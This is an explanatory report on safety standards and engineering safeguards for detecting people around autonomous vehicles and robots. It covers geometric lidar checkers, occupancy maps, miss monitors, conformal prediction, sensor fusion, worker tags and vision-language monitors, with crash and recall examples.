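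UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the writing of its first draft. The standard lists many hazards and design issues that the argument must address, but it does not set a minimum level of performance.

A company that argues its car will stop for wheelchair users has to support that claim with test results and explain why the tests represent real streets. An assessor can reject a weak argument. But the company has good reason to look for evidence that its own product is safe, so a lot depends on how independent and stubborn the assessor is.

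IEC TS 62998, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers sensors that fall outside the older product standards, including combinations of sensors. The manufacturer states what the sensor must detect and in what conditions, then shows that it does so reliably enough for the risk. Of these documents, it comes closest to requiring a detection rate. The result applies only to the objects and conditions the manufacturer chose. If these include only standing adults, meeting the specification does not show that the sensor will detect a worker lying on the floor.

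ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, extra methods can make the second acceptable, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A person detector based on a large neural network would not normally fit the first class. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

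Many builders avoid these difficulties by keeping learned perception out of the safety function. Ding and colleagues' humanoid had its own lidar that stopped it for obstacles, but their safety argument relied on the light curtain instead. This is sensible if the certified sensor covers every place where the machine could hurt someone. If a truck's scanner doesn't cover the space under its forks, a camera might be the only sensor able to protect someone there, and nobody may have assessed how often it misses people.

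### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives the start date as 14 January, but a correction changed it to 20 January, as a table from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows. The Northern Ireland Assembly also gives the later date.

According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, the law requires autonomous mobile machines to travel safely within a defined area, with either physical borders or obstacle detection. The law does not set a detection rate for people.

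An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as such systems built into a machine. This would clearly cover a person detector that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out.

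In July 2026 the EU moved most requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission must write the detailed rules, which have to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI concerned. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on recognised standards under the AI Act.

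Under the AI Act, an AI safety component in a machine counts as high-risk only if the machinery rules require an outside assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore affects both who checks the detector and whether the Act's high-risk requirements apply to it. If the term excludes frozen networks, their manufacturers may avoid those requirements, even though a frozen network can miss people in exactly the same way as one that keeps learning.

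The 2026 amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function. The system's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and functions meant only for convenience or efficiency don't count. A component can still qualify if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people. It is unclear whether a detector that misses a person while working as designed has malfunctioned in this sense.

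The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including that a system be appropriately accurate and that its instructions state how accurate it is. Buyers may therefore be able to compare detection figures for different machines from 2028. Unless the Commission sets a minimum accuracy, each manufacturer will still decide what level is appropriate and defend that choice to an assessor.

### Whether standards reduce injuries

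Direct evidence that these standards reduce injuries is hard to find. The accident records described earlier don't provide it, because they don't group accidents by whether the robot met ISO 10218 or whether its safeguards were switched on.

The number of recorded injuries is also too small to measure a moderate improvement. US employers reported 77 severe robot accidents in eight years, or about 48 per five years. If the 2025 editions reduced them by 30%, employers would report about 34 over the next five years. A difference of 14 could easily be due to chance, and growth in the number of robots could offset it entirely.

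The older safeguards probably work when they are in place, because engineers can measure stopping times, calculate distances and check that a light curtain reacts to a rod, and a robot standing still can't strike anyone. But a longer separation distance would do little for the many workers killed during maintenance, when they are already inside the fence.

The case for the newer documents is weaker because a process or argument can be thorough and still overlook a group of people. These documents are also too recent to have an injury record, and researchers studying humanoids have paid them little attention so far. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer addressed standards.

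## Safeguards tried in experiments and in working systems

Standards mostly leave manufacturers to decide how to protect a person whom the main classifier misses. Most designs engineers have tried add a second source of information, so that one wrong label is not enough to cause a collision. The tests described below counted errors, stops and simulated collisions, but none measured whether injuries fell.

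### A second detector that uses geometry

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, paired a driving system built on neural networks with a simple checker that uses only lidar and can override it. On a flat road, neighbouring beams land far apart but at about the same height. When they hit something upright, such as a leg, the points lie one above another. The checker measures the slope between neighbouring points and treats anything steeper than a set angle, 10 degrees in one test, as an obstacle. It does not classify obstacles, so it treats a person and a cardboard box the same way.

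Engineers can calculate what this method will detect, which they can't yet do for a large neural network. As Bansal, Kim and colleagues showed in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), it detects every obstacle of height y at distance x, under stated conditions, if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. The detection range then limits how fast the car may go:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

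Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the delay before it brakes, and D is the distance it has for stopping. In the researchers' simulation, with an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.7 metres per second, or 40 mph, which implies that D was about 21 metres. If the checker could detect a person lying in the road from only 10 metres, the same car would have to stay below 27 mph.

The checker brakes when it finds an obstacle that the main system has not reported and that the car might hit before it could stop. Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, hiding the vehicle from the main system in a third of them. The checker did as well as a car that braked from the first instant when the speed was below the limit, but more runs ended in a collision above it.

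The researchers also ran the geometric detector on Waymo's published lidar recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, it appeared to miss 163. They examined these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate reference boxes and 10 to a vehicle that the software had split into parts, which left no real misses.

This is a good result, but 16 scenes are a small sample, and the researchers judged their own method's doubtful cases. They also excluded 5,194 obstacles closer to the car than the point where the lowest beam reaches the ground, an area that would include someone who has fallen beside a wheel.

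### What the checker would not catch

The checker is meant for people the main system never detected, and it should also help when the system loses track of someone. It offers less protection when the system detects a person but labels them wrongly. Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among the fatal crashes that motivated their work, but under their published rule the checker doesn't brake for an obstacle the main system has also detected. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an object in roughly the right place for more than five seconds, so the checker would probably not have intervened.

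The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, so it excludes a pedestrian walking into the car's path.

The published results differ on how much the checker slows a car down. In the 2022 simulations, a car passing an obstacle in the next lane braked a little more often with the checker than without it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, by Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), a car with the same design completed one run in ten past an obstacle near its lane and braked to a full stop in the other nine. The results probably differ because the main system could also detect the obstacle in 2022, which left the checker little to correct, while in 2026 the researchers had hidden the obstacle from the main system.

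The 2026 version also uses the main system's lane detection. The checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. With this change the car completed seven runs in ten. When the hidden obstacle was directly ahead, the car never hit it in ten runs with either version of the checker, but hit it every time without the checker. In a separate simulator, the checker sent the obstacle's location to the planning software, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

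These gains depend on correct lane detection and on obstacles that stay where they are. A pedestrian walking across the next lane, as Elaine Herzberg did, would trigger only the weaker response until she reached the car's lane.

### Zoox's separate collision check

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, uses a related design on public roads. Zoox (2026) describes a collision-checking layer that has its own perception and can intervene if the main system's planned path is unsafe. The Next Web (2026) calls this veto power. According to *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, a Zoox job advertisement, the system combines geometric algorithms with deep learning, so a geometric proof like Bansal's could cover at most part of it.

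Zoox's description gives no figures for how often the check intervenes or how often the intervention is correct. The company had driven 3 million miles by August 2026, but Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that its safety framework relies on the company's own methods and is not an independent certification.

On 8 May 2025 an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that below 0.5 metres per second, the software might not detect a person lying at certain places right next to the car. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles.

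The filing mentions a parallel system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but not the separate collision check, so it doesn't show whether that check was active or had the same blind spot. The person was close to the car and low on the ground, like the woman under the Cruise robotaxi. A second detector can help in that situation only if it has a view of that space.

Zoox's cars have also braked when they shouldn't have. In April 2024 a test car in Las Vegas braked needlessly hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later, another test car wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco, according to NHTSA's chronology. The agency's closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), counts four collisions to which the cars' hard braking contributed. All four involved a vulnerable road user,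 and three caused an injury. Neither document identifies the part of the software that braked, but needless braking evidently endangers some of the people that braking is supposed to protect.

### Maps of occupied space

An occupancy map can store the probability that each patch of ground is occupied. Suppose a patch starts at even odds, each lidar point that lands in it multiplies the odds by four, and each beam that passes through it divides them by four. Three points raise the odds to 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

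Bansal and colleagues give a short argument for why a car can avoid a collision without labels. If O₁ to O_M are the areas that M obstacles occupy and x is the car's position, the car is safe as long as x stays outside

O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

Only the combined area the obstacles cover matters, so the car doesn't have to identify each obstacle or determine which part of the area it covers. But the obstacles may move, so the car has to predict what area they will cover a second or two later. Bansal and colleagues accept that labels help with this prediction.

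Software without labels for objects can assume the worst about how they will move. Perception Simplex calculates everywhere an object could get to, given its measured position, its speed and a maximum acceleration. If a person standing still can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and the car needs two seconds to stop, that person could cover ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 metres in that time. Anyone within 4 metres of the car's path would count as a collision risk. On a city street that includes most people at the kerb, so a car that braked for all of them would hardly move.

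Maps can also help when software loses track of someone. If a shopper steps behind a display stand, no beam passes through the patch where the robot last detected her, so the map can keep it marked as occupied. But she may have walked on, so the robot also has to treat the hidden patches around that one as possibly occupied.

Even a brief loss of detection can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested highway scenarios in which a car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The car detected the vehicle again before the impact, but its controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 65 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in that time. A map or tracker that kept a record of the vehicle might have avoided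 the delay, although the study did not test this.

On the road, detecting occupied space made the Cruise robotaxi brake after it had lost track of the woman, though too late to help.

### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes and missed objects

Another approach adds a monitor to detect when the main detector may be unreliable. The monitor measures how far the detector's internal activity is from the activity recorded in training. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar scene, in which the detector may be missing someone.

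Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested monitors of this kind on 150 recorded driving scenes, using a standard lidar detector. A frame counted as bad if the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Of the 6,019 frames, 918 were bad.

The table gives two measures for each monitor. The ranking score is the chance that the monitor rates a random bad frame as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

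| Monitor | Ranking score | Good frames flagged when catching 95% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Distance from the 50 most similar good training frames | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained monitor, four successive frames | 0.704 | 76% |

The detector's confidence did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to have a high score.

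The trained monitor was the best of the three but still far from useful as a trigger for braking. To catch 95% of the bad frames, it would flag about 872 bad frames and 3,870 good ones, so only 18% of its alerts would be correct. If it flagged every frame, 15% would be correct. If it were set to catch only half of the bad frames, about 27% would be correct.

The monitor also doesn't report where the missed object is, so the car couldn't steer around it. A mild response, such as driving more slowly while alerts continue, would suit the monitor better than a hard stop. The car might have time to slow down, because a version of the monitor that predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead ranked frames almost as well as one that looked for misses in the current frame.

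### Conformal prediction with nine pedestrians

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to add a safety margin that meets a stated error rate. Suppose engineers check a detector on nine pedestrians and measure how far each person extends beyond the detector's box on the side nearest the car's path. From smallest to largest, the results are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 22 and 40 centimetres.

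The engineers want the margin to be too small for at most a share α of new pedestrians. With n measurements, they use the kth smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

| Permitted error rate, α | Measurement to use | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8th | 22 cm |
| 10% | 9th | 40 cm |
| 5% | 10th | None, because there are only nine |

If a tenth pedestrian comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks from smallest to largest. It will exceed the 8th smallest of the original nine only if it ranks 9th or 10th, which has a probability of 2 in 10. The engineers don't need to know how the detector works or how its errors are distributed.

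Stricter error limits need more data. A 5% limit needs at least 19 pedestrians, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the permitted error rate equally among the four sides of a box, so a 20% limit for the whole box becomes 5% per side and needs at least 19 pedestrians. The margins can also be wide. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which applies the method to aircraft landings, finds that stricter limits generally produce larger boxes.

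The same method can produce a set of possible labels, for example "bicycle or pedestrian". A planner that treats an object as a pedestrian whenever its set includes "pedestrian" would follow the conservative default. That would help a person whose label is wrong or keeps changing, as long as the set includes the right one.

### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

A larger box helps only if the detector has drawn one. Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier study of railway signals in which, for two of three detectors, no margin could meet the target, because some images had no box to enlarge. To cover people the detector has missed, engineers have to calibrate the confidence threshold instead. They lower it until the average share of missed objects in the calibration images, R, satisfies

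nR ÷ (n + 1) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 images and a 20% limit, R can be at most 19.2%. If the detector produces no box for a person even at the lowest threshold, this method can't recover them.

The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. This is why the threshold that Taylor and colleagues set on clear days failed at night. Theory gives a looser limit for changed conditions, but that limit depends on how much the conditions differ, which engineers seldom know.

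Even when conditions stay the same, the limit holds only on average across all pedestrians. If 3% of pedestrians are children, a detector could miss half of the children and 19% of the adults and still meet a 20% limit. Engineers can calibrate separately for children, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) warns that such guarantees become uninformative when a group has few examples. Nine examples of wheelchair users, for instance, would be too few to support a 5% limit, for the reason given above.

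*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) attributes some failures of its guarantee to errors in the reference labels, including a statue labelled as a person. Its method also doesn't penalise extra detections, such as when it labelled the moon a kite, so a designer who uses it has to measure false alarms separately.

### Sensors that fail together

Cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras fail in different conditions, so combining them should leave fewer people undetected. The effect depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the system reacts when either sensor detects a person, it misses 0.01% of people but raises a false alarm in about 4% of empty scenes. If both sensors must agree, false alarms fall to 0.04% of empty scenes, but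 the system misses about 2% of people, twice as many as one sensor alone.

| When the machine reacts | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone | 1% | 2% |
| Either sensor reports something | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both sensors report something | 1.99% | 0.04% |

It is optimistic to assume that the two sensors fail independently. If a fifth of each sensor's misses come from conditions in which both fail, a machine that reacts when either sensor detects a person misses about 0.21% of people, about 20 times the figure in the table. Better sensors would reduce that rate only slightly unless they also worked in those conditions.

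Strong light is one such condition, because it can overexpose a camera and interfere with lidar. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used simulation to find sensor faults that made Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, behave unsafely. It then recreated selected cases with physical equipment. Between 70% and 100% of these cases failed again, depending on the fault, and strong light had the highest rate. These results show that the simulated failures were realistic, but not how often such failures occur on the road, because the physical tests included only cases that had already failed in simulation.

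On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The car braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. A remote worker then guided it out. The report's account of the incident doesn't specify which sensors the smoke affected.

The cameras and lidars on a car's roof can also share a line of sight, so a parked van can hide a child from both. Warehouses can get round this by mounting a sensor on the ceiling, where it can cover spaces that the vehicle's own sensors can't. Software trained on the same incomplete set of labelled people for both cameras and lidars may also fail to recognise a wheelchair user in data from either.

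### Tags and vests

A worker can carry a radio tag that lets nearby machines detect them. The machine sends a signal, the tag replies, and the machine calculates the distance from the round-trip time. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond in the round-trip time changes the measured distance by about 15 centimetres. Amazon has used vests with tags of this kind for workers who enter the areas where its warehouse robots move.

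A tag can address all five ways a machine can miss a person, for the person wearing it. It works when the wearer is crouching, behind a shelf or holding a box, and it can protect someone near a machine that has no other way to detect people. It can still fail if the battery is flat or if metal or the wearer's own body blocks the signal.

A safeguard that relies on tags doesn't protect anyone without one. The man who died in Goseong worked for an outside company, and visiting technicians are among the people most likely to arrive without the site's tag. Firefighters and members of the public won't have one.

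Tags can increase the danger to people who don't wear them if the site relies on the tags to run its machines faster. Doubling a vehicle's speed from 1 to 2 metres per second quadruples its braking distance, whether or not the person in its path wears a tag. Suppose tags cut the wearers' risk by 90%, but the faster machines triple the risk to everyone else. If 99% of people wear tags, the average risk falls by 87%, so the site's injury record will look excellent even though the risk to the other 1% has tripled. If fewer than about 69% wear them, the average risk rises too.

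A machine receives no signal when nobody is there, but also when somebody has left their tag in a locker. Designers should therefore use a tag's signal only as an extra reason for the machine to stop, and never treat the lack of a signal as permission to move.

### Vision-language models as a second opinion

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, are trained on a far wider range of scenes than a typical pedestrian detector. An engineer can draw a car's planned path on a camera image and ask such a model whether the path is safe.

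*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models in a driving simulator. The scenarios included hard braking, walls and pedestrians on the road. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. The test had 2,489 unsafe frames and 12,832 safe ones.

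| Model | Method | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen | Calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos | Model's own answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos | Calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The models' own answers were almost useless as a safeguard. For the calibrated version, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity and used conformal prediction to set separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths. The method gave more weight to past scenes that resembled the current one. The improvement shows that the models' internal activity contained useful information that was missing from their answers. When the researchers calibrated the models' original scores without the classifier, the monitor had to flag more than 95% of safe frames.

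About a quarter of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms were correct in a test where 16% of the frames were unsafe, far more than in ordinary driving. If one frame in 10,000 were unsafe, the same monitor would raise about 5,800 false alarms for each correct one. Marques and colleagues suggest a separate response when the monitor can't rule out either answer, as happened in more than a third of frames with both models. In those cases, slowing slightly would make more sense than stopping.

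The second opinion is also not fully independent, because the language model uses a camera image. Glare that hides a pedestrian from the car's main camera may hide them from the model too.

*MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) describes a vision-language model that was used daily for four months to look for breaches of safety rules at a mine. Human inspectors checked its findings. Feedback from people had earlier raised its accuracy on the researchers' data from about 70% to 77%. At the mine, all 12 of its reports of missing helmets and all 18 of its reports of phone use were correct. Most of its errors concerned actions that are harder to judge from an image, such as climbing on railings or failing to hold a handrail. The model controlled no machines, so its results provide little evidence about whether such a model could stop a robot in time.

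### From fewer errors to fewer injuries

| Safeguard | Failures it can address | Where engineers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric checker | Not detected; recognised, then lost | Simulation and recorded data; Zoox runs a related system on the road |
| Occupancy map | Wrong label; changing label; recognised, then lost | On the road, including one Cruise crash |
| Monitor for missed objects | Not detected; recognised, then lost | Recorded data |
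| Conformal prediction | Wrong or changing label; weak detections that a higher threshold would discard | Recorded data and simulation |
| Several kinds of sensor | Not detected; recognised, then lost | Physical fault tests and on the road |
| Tags and vests | All five, for wearers only | Working warehouses |
| Vision-language model | Not detected; wrong label | Simulation; a mine, without control of machines |

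The best evidence that a safeguard prevents harm on the road is for ordinary automatic emergency braking (AEB). IIHS found that cars with AEB had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes. AEB in those cars backs up a human driver, so the figure doesn't show how much a similar check would help a car driven by software. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that it could help a lot, but they cover only one crash. Waymo's cars have a low rate of pedestrian injuries and use several kinds of sensor, but nobody has separated the effect of the sensors from that of the software or the driving style.

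A direct trial of a new checker would take about 3.6 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars have had one pedestrian-injury crash every 39 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the checker halved this rate, a company would need to drive roughly 1.8 billion miles without it, enough for about 46 such crashes, and the same distance with it. Few companies would leave a promising safeguard switched off for that many miles.

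A cheaper method is to run the checker in the background without letting it brake, and count how often it reports a person the main software missed. Engineers can review the recordings to separate real people from false alarms. The count would still leave out anyone both systems missed.
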